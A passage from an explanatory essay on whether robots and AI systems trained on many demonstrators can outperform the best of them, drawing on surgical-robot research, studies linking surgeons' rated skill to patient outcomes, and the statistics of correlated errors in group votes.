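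For the recovery demonstrations, the assistant deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as with the gripper beside the tissue it should have grasped, and then showed how to correct it. The robot uses these recordings to recover from its own mistakes, according to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025). A high-level network detects from the camera images whether something has gone wrong. It issues the next task if nothing has, and otherwise a correction in words, such as an instruction to move the left gripper closer. A low-level network turns the instruction into movement. The researchers also fine-tuned the high-level network with further verbal corrections, in the manner of DAgger.

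The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight new gallbladders without anyone correcting it, although people loaded clips and changed tools. It made mistakes but recovered from them. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level network recognised whether a correction was necessary 95 per cent of the time, but chose the right one of 18 corrections only 70 per cent of the time. The network issued a new instruction every three seconds, which probably gave it a chance to replace a wrong correction before the robot did harm. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly and over shorter distances but was 41 per cent slower.

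Eight successes are weak evidence of reliability. A robot that failed in 10 per cent of operations, like D, would still have a 43 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The training data also left out about 10 per cent of the gallbladders because of unusual anatomy, where a surgeon's judgement may matter most. Tissue outside the body also does not bleed or move with breathing. Still, people who were not surgeons taught the robot a surgical procedure, and more than a quarter of their demonstrations were devoted to recovery. It is unclear whether surgeons' recordings would have produced a better robot.

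### Robots that improve with practice

A robot that learns from corrections is still limited to what a person can show it. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) argue in *π\*0.6* that corrections alone are unlikely to be enough. Taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, even experts do it inconsistently, and no one can correct subtle faults such as being slightly slow. Their method, Recap, therefore combines demonstrations and corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and learns from the results.

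After learning from demonstrations, the robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the current situation how many steps remain before success, with a large penalty for failure. An action counts as good if it leads to sufficiently better progress than the value function predicted. The policy trains on all the actions, each labeled as good or not, and then runs with the label set to "good". A return-conditioned policy works in much the same way but labels whole recordings.

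Labelling individual actions matters when a failure appears long after its cause. A robot making espresso may struggle to fit the coffee holder into the machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. Ideally, the value function's prediction drops at the bad grip, so training discourages the grip rather than the later attempt to insert the holder.

Practice more than doubled the robot's successful completions per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any human corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Its failure rate of 3 per cent is still three times A's. Amin and colleagues compared the robot with its earlier versions and not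 with its demonstrators, so the results don't show whether it became more reliable than they were.

A later experiment included the human demonstrators, but it measured speed. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a small network learned to adjust the actions that a large model proposed for short, precise movements. It stayed close to the proposals unless it learned that something else worked better. One task was to plug in an Ethernet cable.

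| Performer | Median steps to insert the cable |
|---|---|
| Large model before practice | 228 |
| Human operators | 146 |
| After practice | 66 |

Before practice, the model was slower than the human demonstrators. After 15 minutes of recorded practice, half of its attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the dataset. Voting and weighting only choose among demonstrated actions, so they would be unlikely to produce this speed. But a robot can be faster than every demonstrator and still fail more often.

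The results of practice can also become material for imitation. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single model that learned from human demonstrations and from the attempts of robots that had practised with Recap. It matched the success rates of the separately trained robots and sometimes worked faster. Simply merging all the data did not work well, so the developers labelled recordings by quality and speed. This supports the use of skill labels, although some of the best performers here were robots that had learned from their own practice as well as from copying people.

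### Medical test scores

AI systems now outscore doctors on many medical exams and written diagnostic cases. These scores don't show that imitating many clinicians produces something better than any one of them, because the systems are not products of imitation alone. Developers first train them to predict text, then usually apply reinforcement learning, with rewards from human ratings or automatic checks of the answers. A high score could come from either stage. Besides records of what clinicians do, the text includes trial results that show which treatments worked.

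A fairer test would train a model only on the recorded decisions of a group of clinicians, then compare it with each of them on the same new cases. Compounding errors are also less of a problem in written tests. Physical Intelligence notes that these errors matter less for systems that produce a static output, such as a language model's answer, than for robots, because each movement a robot makes changes the situation it faces next. A high exam score is therefore weak evidence of how reliably a model trained by imitation would carry out an operation.

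### What trial and error requires

The main objection to the feedback view is that practice needs an outcome someone can measure and a safe place to fail. Robots folding shirts have both, though Amin and colleagues still relied on people to judge the attempts, intervene and reset the scene. The 1,200 attempts behind the 97 per cent success rate would be unacceptable on patients. In surgery, a complication may also appear weeks later and may have more to do with the patient's health than with what the surgeon did.

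Reliable policies also have few failures to learn from, and each improvement makes the remaining failures rarer. And practice could make a robot faster but less reliable if the reward penalizes failure too lightly. Recap subtracts one point for every step and a large number of points for a failure, so the size of the failure penalty determines how much risk the robot should accept to save time.

Practising in a simulator avoids the danger to patients. *Artificial Intelligence Surgery*, a review from 2021, found that most research on reinforcement learning in surgery took place in simulation. A more recent review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, covers systems that practise inside a learned model of how tissue and instruments behave. On one simulation platform it mentions, policies completed just over half of their attempts at long surgical tasks,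 far below the reliability of any of the five demonstrators.

A policy that practices in a learned simulator can also exploit the simulator's errors. If simulated tissue never tears, the policy can learn to pull harder than a real patient could tolerate and still score well. *Physical AI* concludes that such simulators can help screen policies and predict risks but cannot replace separate safety mechanisms or measurements of real outcomes.

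Developers can combine the approaches, as the surgical robot's makers did when they staged errors on animal tissue. But this covers only the mistakes that someone thought to stage. When a learner can neither practice nor have its results measured promptly, its reliability still depends heavily on the people who made the recordings.

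## How much surgeons differ in skill and what patients' outcomes show

The more surgeons differ in skill, the more patients would lose if a robot performed like the average surgeon instead of the best. Since 2013, researchers have studied these differences by asking surgeons to rate videos of each other's operations, then comparing the ratings with the patients' outcomes. The videos resemble the recordings a surgical robot would learn from.

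### Ratings and complications

Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, studied 20 Michigan surgeons who perform weight-loss operations. Each submitted one video of a gastric bypass, a keyhole operation that makes a small pouch from the top of the stomach and joins it to the small intestine. At least ten other surgeons scored each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The 20 surgeons' average scores ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers compared these scores with complication rates from an audited registry of 10,343 patients, adjusted for how ill each surgeon's patients were.

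| Outcome of gastric bypass | Lowest-rated quarter | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Reoperation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

Each quarter contains only five surgeons. Out of 1,000 patients, about 145 would have a complication with the lowest-rated five surgeons and 52 with the highest-rated five. The death rate was five times as high for the lowest-rated group, but very few patients died. If each group had treated a quarter of the patients, these rates would mean about seven deaths in the lowest-rated group and one in the highest-rated group.

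A group in Illinois found a smaller difference in colon surgery. Seventeen surgeons each submitted a video of a keyhole operation to remove the right side of the colon, and at least ten peers and two specialists scored each video. The scores ranged from 2.8 to 4.6. Some faults were basic, and raters judged that the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had inserted the instrument ports safely only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the highest-rated quarter. The researchers then looked up the surgeons' results for all colectomies (operations to remove part or all of the colon).

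| Outcome within 30 days of colectomy | Lowest-rated quarter | Middle half | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 20.6% | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| Reoperation | 7.2% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Death | 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Here the lowest-rated surgeons had 1.3 times the complication rate of the highest-rated, compared with 2.8 times in Michigan, and deaths hardly differed.

Skill scores accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation between the Illinois surgeons' complication rates, but knowing them would improve predictions of a surgeon's rate only slightly. The rates averaged 18.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so guessing 18 per cent for every surgeon would typically be wrong by about 3.2 points. Using the skill scores would reduce the typical error to about 2.8 points. The rest of the variation could come from judgement that a video doesn't show, the hospital's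 care after the operation, differences between patients that the adjustment missed, or chance.

The Illinois researchers also separated complications that a surgeon's technique should affect, such as bleeding and wounds that reopen, from those it should affect little, such as pneumonia and heart attacks. If highly rated surgeons simply had healthier patients, both kinds should be rarer among their patients. Skill scores accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in the first kind and 3 per cent in the second, which supports the idea that technique itself matters. But the second kind was also somewhat rarer for the highest-rated surgeons, at 21.5 per cent compared with 24.3, and the study had too few surgeons to rule out a real difference.

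The figure for the lowest-rated quarter is much less reliable than it appears in the table. Those four surgeons performed only 26 of the 1,120 colectomies, while the highest-rated five performed 642. A rate of 20.6 per cent in 26 patients is about five people, and chance alone would typically put such a rate about 8 percentage points away from the true value. The researchers used a statistical model that pulls estimates for surgeons with few cases towards the average. This prevents extreme estimates, but it means that the figure for these four is based mostly on other data, perhaps their colleagues' results, because the model also allowed for differences between hospitals.

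Woods, Liberman and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes*, combined seven studies of this kind, covering 151 surgeons and 17,932 operations. The odds of a reoperation were 0.44 times as high for patients of the highest-rated quarter of surgeons as for patients of the lowest-rated quarter (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.83). For a broad measure of any poor outcome, the odds ratio was 0.37. The differences in deaths, infections, leaks and readmissions all favoured the highly rated surgeons but were not statistically significant.

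The combined figures add less to the individual studies than the totals suggest. More than half of the operations were Birkmeyer and colleagues' gastric bypasses, and Woods and colleagues acknowledge that this study dominates the results. Some of the intervals are also far too narrow. For haemorrhage, the odds ratio was 0.66 with an interval of 0.65 to 0.68, a precision that would normally require around 10,000 haemorrhages in each group. The interval is probably this narrow because the method calculates uncertainty partly from how closely the studies agree, and the only two studies of haemorrhage happened to agree almost exactly. Caresyntax, a surgical video company, paid for the review and employs its first author.

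In the combined results, the largest difference was in medical complications, such as pneumonia and heart problems, with an odds ratio of 0.23. This suggests that something other than technique contributed to the difference. Longer operations might cause some of these complications, but so might differences in patients or hospital care. The result also conflicts with the Illinois check, in which such complications had little to do with skill scores.

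Another review, *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023), found 12 studies that compared ratings of keyhole surgery with patients' outcomes, and counted 11 as showing a positive association. This count is a poor measure of how consistent the results are, because a study can find a difference in one outcome and none in the rest. One of the 12 studies, with 37,074 patients, compared the highest-rated and lowest-rated surgeons on eight outcomes, and only leaks differed significantly.

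### Survival after colon cancer

Complications are a short-term measure, and cancer surgery is meant to extend lives. Stenger's *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer* (2020) reports a study of survival by Brajcich and colleagues, who used scores from the same Illinois programme. They followed 609 patients of 15 surgeons. Five years after the operation, 79 per cent of patients treated by the highest-rated third of surgeons were alive, compared with 55 per cent for the middle third and 60 per cent for the lowest third. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate among patients of the highest-rated surgeons was 0.31 times the rate among patients of the lowest-rated.

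The ratio was still 0.35 when the researchers excluded everyone who died within 90 days, so deaths caused directly by the operation do not explain the result. There is also little support for the most obvious explanation, that skilled surgeons remove cancers more completely. They took out slightly more lymph nodes for examination, an average of 24 compared with 20, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment.

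For cancers that had grown through the bowel wall without reaching the lymph nodes, patients of the highest-rated surgeons died at about a seventh of the rate of the lowest-rated surgeons' patients. A difference this large is hard to attribute to technique alone, especially as the same programme had found only a 5-point difference in complications. According to the American College of Surgeons' *Colon cancer surgery performed by highly skilled surgeons improves long-term survival* (2020), the five highest-rated surgeons also performed more than twice as many operations as the others. Busy surgeons may work in hospitals with better cancer care, and Brajcich and colleagues suggest that skill scores may partly reflect how closely surgeons follow treatment guidelines. The survival figures therefore show that patients did better with these surgeons, but they don't show that a robot copying the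 surgeons' hand movements would achieve the same survival.

### Outcomes on which highly rated surgeons did no better

Bypass surgery showed the largest difference in complications, but patients of the highest-rated and lowest-rated surgeons had about the same weight loss, which is the operation's main purpose. Michigan researchers later examined 3,631 patients of the 20 bypass surgeons one year after surgery. Patients of the highest-rated quarter of surgeons had lost 67.2 per cent of their excess weight, and those of the lowest-rated quarter 68.5 per cent. High blood pressure and sleep apnoea had cleared up about equally often in both groups. Among patients with diabetes, the disease had cleared up in 72.8 per cent of those treated by the highest-rated surgeons and 78.8 per cent of those treated by the lowest-rated.

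The diabetes result may be due to chance, since it was the only significant difference among several comparisons. The equal weight loss is easier to explain, because a bypass that doesn't leak or bleed changes digestion in much the same way whoever performed it, and the patient's eating habits then matter more than the neatness of the stitching. The follow-up included only patients with records at one year, about a third as many as in the study of complications. The seven studies that Woods and colleagues combined don't include this follow-up or the failed prediction for a second weight-loss operation, described below.

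The most recent study found no link even between skill and complications. Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026), in *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, examined 164 robotic operations on the oesophagus, stomach, liver and pancreas at four hospitals. At least two expert surgeons scored video of each operation on five aspects of technique, for a total of 5 to 25. These operations are risky, and 52 per cent of the patients had a complication. Each extra point of skill was associated with 1.22 times the odds of a complication, the opposite of what the researchers expected. But the interval around that estimate, 0.81 to 1.84, is consistent with no effect.

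The scores varied too little for the study to have detected much effect of skill. The average was 19.9, with a standard deviation of 0.86. Divided across the five aspects scored, that is 0.17 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.6 among the Illinois surgeons.

The interval for the 2026 result is also compatible with a benefit about as large as the one in Michigan. A full point on the five-point scale corresponds to five points on the 25-point total. At the favourable end of the interval, each point on the total multiplies the odds of a complication by 0.81, so five points multiply them by about 0.35. In Michigan, the odds of a complication after gastric bypass with the highest-rated quarter of surgeons were 0.32 times those with the lowest-rated quarter.

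The analysis may also have understated any benefit of skill, because Favazza and colleagues included the length of the operation as a separate factor. Each extra hour raised the odds of a complication by about half, and operations with higher skill scores tended to be shorter. If skilled surgeons avoid complications partly by finishing sooner, comparing operations of equal length leaves out that part of the benefit. But length also reflects how difficult the case was, so leaving it out would have made skill harder to separate from difficulty. The raters scored short segments of each operation without taking its difficulty into account, which the researchers consider a weakness of the method.

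### Skill in one operation and results in another

A developer who wants to copy the best surgeon needs to know whether the same person is best at different operations. Soon after the first Michigan results, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), pointed out that surgeons perform gastric bypass in a fairly standard way and that those results might not hold for other types of surgery.

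Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, tested this with sleeve gastrectomy, another weight-loss operation, in which the surgeon removes most of the stomach and leaves a narrow tube. They compared 20 surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with the outcomes of their sleeve patients. The complication rate was 5.7 per cent for the highest-rated quarter, 6.4 per cent for the middle half and 5.5 per cent for the lowest-rated quarter. The highest-rated surgeons took 76 minutes, compared with 88 for the lowest-rated, but their patients had no fewer complications, readmissions or reoperations.

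This could mean that being good at a bypass doesn't make a surgeon good at a sleeve. It could also mean that skill makes little difference to sleeve complications, whichever operation the raters watch. The later *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) favours the second explanation. For this study, 25 surgeons submitted videos of the sleeve operation, and their scores ranged from 2.7 to 4.6. The correlation between skill and the overall complication rate was 0.21, so highly rated surgeons had slightly more complications, though this could easily have arisen by chance.

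With 25 surgeons, a standard approximation puts the true correlation between about −0.20 and 0.56. That range rules out a protective effect as strong as the one among the Illinois colon surgeons, where the correlation was −0.54. The sleeve is less demanding than the bypass, so it gives a weak surgeon fewer chances to make mistakes.

Highly rated surgeons did have lower rates of some specific complications, including obstruction and haemorrhage. Reoperation rates were 0.24 per cent for the highest-rated quarter and 0.92 per cent for the lowest. Both reoperation rates are based on very few cases. If each group had performed a quarter of the study's 3,607 operations, there would have been about two reoperations in the highest-rated group and eight in the lowest.

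The highly rated surgeons also made different choices during the operation. Five out of six reinforced the line of staples that closes the stomach, and five out of six checked their work with a camera inside it, while none of the lowest-rated group did either. If such choices explain the lower rates of bleeding and reoperation, a robot would need to copy the decision to reinforce the staples, which is much easier than learning to move more steadily. Nobody has separated the effect of these choices from the effect of hand skill, and the highest-rated surgeons also performed about three times as many sleeve operations a year.

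The Illinois researchers, by contrast, found that skill did carry over. They compared the colectomy scores with results for all 3,063 operations the 17 surgeons performed. Complication rates were 9.4 per cent for the lowest-rated quarter, 8.2 per cent for the middle half and 6.9 per cent for the highest-rated quarter. Skill scores accounted for 28 per cent of the variation between surgeons, about the same as for colectomies alone. The researchers suggest that weight-loss surgeons are a poor test of whether skill carries over, because nearly all have specialist training and perform little else.

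This is better evidence than the colectomy result in one respect, because the lowest-rated surgeons performed 505 of these operations, compared with 26 colectomies. But the total includes the colectomies, which made up 63 per cent of the highest-rated surgeons' operations and only 5 per cent of the lowest-rated surgeons'. Case mix, the difficulty of the cases a practitioner happens to handle, is therefore a serious problem here, and the result depends heavily on how well the model adjusted for different types of operation.

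Brajcich and colleagues found some further evidence that skill in keyhole surgery carries over to open surgery, where surgeons work through a large incision. In 307 open operations, patients whose surgeons were rated in the top third for keyhole surgery died at 0.41 times the rate of patients whose surgeons were in the bottom third, and the figure for the middle third was also 0.41. Survival did not rise steadily with the score, so the ratings may have separated a weak group from the other surgeons without ranking those others.

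A surgeon with good general technique could have fewer complications in demanding operations and ordinary results in easy ones. That would fit both the Illinois and the Michigan findings, so they don't show that each operation has its own best surgeon. A proper test would rate the same surgeons on two demanding operations, with enough patients for each.

### Few surgeons, most of them volunteers

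The number of surgeons mainly determines how precisely these studies can measure the relationship between skill and results, so large numbers of patients can make them look more precise than they are. The three studies with the clearest effects had 20, 17 and 15 surgeons. With 17 surgeons, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of that size would have about a 20 per cent chance of detecting it (its statistical power). Any significant result would also exaggerate the true correlation by at least 60 per cent, because it would have to be 0.48 or more. For the Illinois surgeons' correlation of −0.54, the same approximation as before gives a range from about −0.08 to −0.81.

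The surgeons also chose to take part. In an interview with Reames (2013), *Technical Skill and Surgical Outcomes*, Birkmeyer says the hardest part of the Michigan study was getting surgeons to participate, because submitting a video of oneself for rating is threatening. In Illinois, 17 of the 391 surgeons in the registry took part. If the weakest surgeons stayed away, the real differences are larger than the studies suggest. But the Illinois researchers thought some weak surgeons might have volunteered because they wanted advice.

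Participants usually chose which operation to submit, and most probably sent one that went well, so the ratings may reflect a surgeon's good days better than their usual performance. In five of the 17 Illinois videos, the submitting surgeon was not the main person operating, because trainees often take part. Those scores could partly reflect the trainee's skill, which would weaken any relationship with the surgeon's own results. Anyone collecting surgical recordings to train a robot would also have trouble knowing whose skill they show.

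The ratings in Illinois also came after the operations. Surgeons submitted their videos in or after 2016, while the outcomes dated from January 2014 to June 2016. The scores matched past results, which is easier than predicting new ones, and a surgeon can improve or decline in two years.

More fundamentally, nobody assigned patients to surgeons at random. Highly rated surgeons tended to operate more often. That practice may have made them more skilful, but they may also have worked in larger hospitals with more experienced nurses and anaesthetists. Risk adjustment accounts for what the registry records about patients, not for differences in their care. This matters to a developer because a policy can learn only what the recordings contain. If half of the difference in complications came from better care on the ward, a perfect copy of the best surgeon's movements, used in an average hospital,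 would achieve only half of the improvement.

### How far the average falls short of the best

For a robot that copies every surgeon, the relevant gap is between the highest-rated surgeons and the average, which is smaller than the gap between the highest-rated and the lowest-rated. The Illinois figures include the average, and the sleeve study's average comes from weighting its three groups by size. For gastric bypass, the figures below assume that the average is midway between the highest-rated and lowest-rated quarters.

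| Operation | Complications per 1,000 patients, average surgeon | Complications per 1,000 patients, highest-rated quarter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric bypass, Michigan | about 99 | 52 | about 47 |
| Colectomy, Illinois | 180 | 155 | 25 |
| All operations, Illinois | 81 | 69 | 12 |
| Sleeve gastrectomy, Michigan | 60 | 57 | 3 |

In gastric bypass, the average surgeon had nearly twice as many complications as the highest-rated quarter of surgeons, compared with about a sixth more in the Illinois operations and almost the same number in sleeve gastrectomy. In the running example, the average failure rate of A to E is six times A's, a much larger ratio than in any of these operations. But the absolute difference, 50 failures per 1,000 cases, is close to the estimate for gastric bypass.

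The best individual surgeon is probably better than the highest-rated quarter as a whole. If the Illinois surgeons' complication rates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the best of 17 would be expected to have a rate of about 12 per cent. The average rate of 18 per cent is one and a half times as high. This estimate is rough because the model had already pulled the rates towards the average, and the remaining spread could still include differences between hospitals and patients. It also doesn't identify the best surgeon. Doing that from results alone could take hundreds of operations or more by each surgeon.

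Complication rates also understate how much surgeons differ in the mistakes they make, because some complications would happen whoever operated. Suppose 12 per cent of colectomy patients would have a complication even after a faultless operation. The average surgeon would be responsible for complications in another 6 per cent of patients and the highest-rated quarter for 3.5 per cent, a ratio of 1.7, compared with 1.2 for all complications. Nobody knows the true unavoidable rate, so the real ratio could be higher or lower.

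If the whole difference came from technique, a robot with the skill of an average surgeon would cause roughly 470 more complications in 10,000 gastric bypasses than one with the skill of the highest-rated quarter. For sleeve gastrectomy, the difference would be about 30, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in these studies. A developer would therefore gain much more from choosing demonstrators carefully for gastric bypass than for sleeve gastrectomy.

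Ordinary credentials would not help much with that choice. In the interview with Reames, Birkmeyer accepts that neither years in practice nor specialist training after residency was associated with the skill ratings. He believes surgeons plateau by their mid-40s, and the average participant was about that age or slightly older. The highest-rated and lowest-rated quarters of surgeons had each practiced for an average of 11 years.

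### One best surgeon or several

Which surgeon is best can also depend on which outcome matters most. Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024), in *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, studied ten Michigan surgeons who use a robot to remove kidney tumours while saving the rest of the kidney. Other surgeons scored video clips of six steps of the operation, and the overall scores ranged from 3.5 to 4.7. The researchers estimated how the risk of each poor outcome changed with each extra point of skill.

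| Outcome | Change in risk per extra point of skill |
|---|---|
| Hospital stay of more than three days | −6.8 points |
| Blood loss of more than 500 ml | −2.6 points |
| Cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue | −8.2 points |
| Emergency visit within 30 days | −3.9 points |
| Readmission within 30 days | −5.7 points |
| Kidney without blood supply for more than 30 minutes | +9.4 points |

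The last result in the table is in the wrong direction, with higher-rated surgeons leaving the kidney without blood for longer. Surgeons clamp the kidney's artery while they cut out the tumour and sew up the wound, and a long interruption can damage the kidney. Wang and colleagues suggest that highly rated surgeons receive more difficult cases. This is plausible, especially since the measure of tumour difficulty used for risk adjustment was missing for 181 of the 569 patients. If they are right, the table probably underestimates the other advantages of highly rated surgeons. Another possibility is that these surgeons take longer because they cut and sew more carefully to remove the whole tumour. In that case, a developer who chose demonstrators by speed would get a robot that was worse at removing cancer.

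The pattern across outcomes is informative, but the exact sizes of these estimates are much less certain than the researchers' calculations imply. For cancer cells at the edge of the tissue, the calculations give an interval of −9.2 to −7.2 points, which is implausibly narrow for ten surgeons unless their results fell almost exactly on a straight line. The researchers appear to have treated the predicted risks of many patients as if they were independent evidence about skill. The surgeons also performed a median of only nine of these operations a year.

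The evidence from these operations doesn't support using one ranking of surgeons for every purpose, though it doesn't suggest that rankings are arbitrary. In gastric bypass, the highly rated surgeons had fewer complications, reoperations and readmissions, so a developer concerned with safety could reasonably treat them as the best demonstrators. But their patients did not lose more weight, so a developer concerned only with weight loss would have no reason to prefer them. Weighting surgeons by expertise would therefore require specifying the operation and the outcome, much as ILEED lets a demonstrator's skill vary by situation.

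Quality also varies within one person's work. In one of the seven studies that Woods and colleagues combined, videos of 46 prostate operations by a single surgeon were rated on two scales. Higher ratings were associated with better bladder control three months later. Some patients' anatomy may have made the operation harder and recovery slower, so the ratings don't necessarily reflect how well the surgeon was operating that day. If the link is real, even a dataset recorded entirely by the best surgeon would include some operations that are more worth copying than others.

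## Whether demonstrators make the same mistakes

Complication rates show how often surgeons fail, but not whether they fail on the same kinds of patients. This matters a great deal for a policy that always takes its most probable action, but not for one that samples its actions with the probabilities it learned, which fails at the group's average rate either way. Suppose five people each fail in 6 per cent of cases. Their majority vote fails in only 0.2 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, but in 6 per cent if they always fail together, as the averaging view predicts.

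### Why more people eventually stop helping

A standard formula shows how much shared error limits a group. Suppose n people each estimate the width of a tumour. Each person's error has variance s², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

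$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\, r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the first does not, so the variance never falls below rs², however many people join the group.

| People | Variance if r = 0 | Variance if r = 0.1 | Variance if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s² | s² | s² |
| 5 | 0.20 s² | 0.28 s² | 0.44 s² |
| 9 | 0.11 s² | 0.20 s² | 0.38 s² |
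| 100 | 0.01 s² | 0.11 s² | 0.31 s² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.10 s² | 0.30 s² |

With a correlation of even 0.1 between demonstrators' errors, 100 people are no more reliable than about nine independent ones. At 0.3, a group of any size is no more reliable than 3.3 independent people.

The formula also applies to votes if a wrong choice counts as 1 and a right choice as 0, because the average is then the share of people who are wrong. Correlation doesn't change the mean of that share, so it doesn't matter on the averaging view. But correlation makes the share vary more from case to case, and a vote fails whenever the share exceeds one half.

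### A mistake that C, D and E share

In the running example, the vote of A to E failed in 0.13 per cent of cases when their errors were independent. Now suppose that C, D and E always choose the same wrong action in one situation, such as an unusual anatomy, which makes up 4 per cent of cases. They make fewer errors elsewhere, so their overall failure rates are still 5, 10 and 12 per cent. All other errors are independent.

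| How the policy chooses | Failures in 1,000 cases, independent errors | Failures in 1,000 cases, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the pool | 60 | 60 |
| Copies A alone | 10 | 10 |
| Plain vote | 1.3 | 40.3 |
| Vote with weights from true failure rates | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Vote with weights inferred from agreement | 0.8 | 40.3 |

The plain vote now fails four times as often as A. Nearly all its failures occur in the one situation, where it is always wrong. A policy that sampled its actions would be right there about 40 per cent of the time. Even if the situation made up only 0.9 per cent of cases, the vote would lose its whole advantage and fail about as often as A.

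Log-odds weights based on the true failure rates correct the mistake, because A and B outweigh the other three by 8.5 to 7.1. This is partly luck, because the log-odds rule assumes independent errors and so counts C, D and E as three separate pieces of evidence. If D and E improved until they failed as rarely as C, the three would win by 8.8 to 8.5 and the mistake would return. It could also return if A's skill were poorly estimated. For example, if A happened to fail in 4 per cent of test cases instead of 1, A and B would lose narrowly.

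When nobody knows the right answers, a developer has to infer how much weight to give each person from how much people agree with each other, as Dawid and Skene did. A simple version treats how often each person disagrees with the majority as that person's failure rate.

| Demonstrator | True failure rate | Disagreement with the majority | Weight from true rate | Weight from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
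| A | 1% | 4.9% | 4.60 | 2.96 |
| B | 2% | 5.8% | 3.89 | 2.78 |
| C | 5% | 1.0% | 2.94 | 4.59 |
| D | 10% | 6.0% | 2.20 | 2.75 |
| E | 12% | 8.0% | 1.99 | 2.45 |

C looks like the best of the five because it makes the shared mistake and few others. A and B look wrong each time they avoid that mistake. Under the new weights, the wrong action wins by 9.8 to 5.7, a wider margin than the right action had under the true weights. The new weights give the same answer as a plain vote in every case, so repeating the procedure changes nothing. More recordings wouldn't help either, since the table already assumes unlimited data.

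Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, give a formula that explains the reversal. They compare how often two people, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, agree with a third person whose accuracy is p. The expected difference in agreement is

$$(p_1 - p_2)(2p - 1)$$

If the third person's accuracy, p, is above one half, the more accurate of the other two agrees with them more often. In the situation that C, D and E misread, average accuracy is only about 40 per cent, so p is typically below one half and the more accurate person agrees less often.

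Situations like this occur in real data but don't seem to dominate. In data on 101 radiologists and 40 dermatologists, Kurvers and colleagues found that doctors who agreed more with their peers were usually more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.56 for radiologists and 0.83 for dermatologists. This suggests that weak performers often make different mistakes from one another. But agreement did not indicate accuracy on cases where the majority was wrong, and a vote can't correct those cases.

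A shared mistake also does less harm if the people who make it record fewer of the cases it affects. A and B would win an unweighted vote if each recorded more than 1.5 times as many of those cases as each of the others. Abreu and colleagues call this selection, and it may fail if people don't know which cases they get wrong.

### Groups of doctors compared with their best member

Medical images are a good test of voting because many doctors can judge the same image separately and researchers can later find out who was right. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. They drew groups of up to 15 radiologists at random and combined the members' decisions on whether to recall each woman for further tests. On average, the groups found more cancers than their best member and recalled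 fewer healthy women. Weighting the radiologists by the log-odds rule improved the results only slightly.

The gains levelled off at about nine readers, which could happen either because the radiologists shared some errors or because their errors were independent and few remained, so the size of the gains is more informative. Single radiologists recalled 76 per cent of women with cancer and 34 per cent of those without. Depending on how many votes it required for a recall, a group of five could either raise the first figure to 86 per cent or lower the second to 23 per cent, with the other staying about the same. If the radiologists' errors had been independent, a simple majority of five would have recalled 91 per cent of women with cancer and 21 per cent of those without. The radiologists therefore shared a substantial part of their errors, but the group still did better than its best member.

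Groups don't always do better than their best member. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, Kurvers and colleagues tested voting on more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. A group did better than its best doctor only when its members were similarly accurate, and following the best doctor was better when their accuracy differed too much.

In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) later estimated how similar raters' accuracy must be for a group's vote to beat its best member. They studied 13 raters who each judged 300 X-rays of the lower spine, and 14 who judged sets of 100 MRI scans. They scored each rater by Youden's index, which is the share of abnormal images the rater recognises plus the share of normal images the rater clears, minus 1. For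 every possible group of three, they chose the best rater on 70 per cent of the images and compared that person with the group's vote on the rest. The vote was better when the average gap between members' indices was below about 0.17, and the best rater was better when the gap was larger. For example, a rater who recognises 85 per cent of abnormal images and clears 90 per cent of normal ones has an index of 0.75. A rater who manages 75 and 83 per cent has an index of 0.58, which is 0.17 lower.

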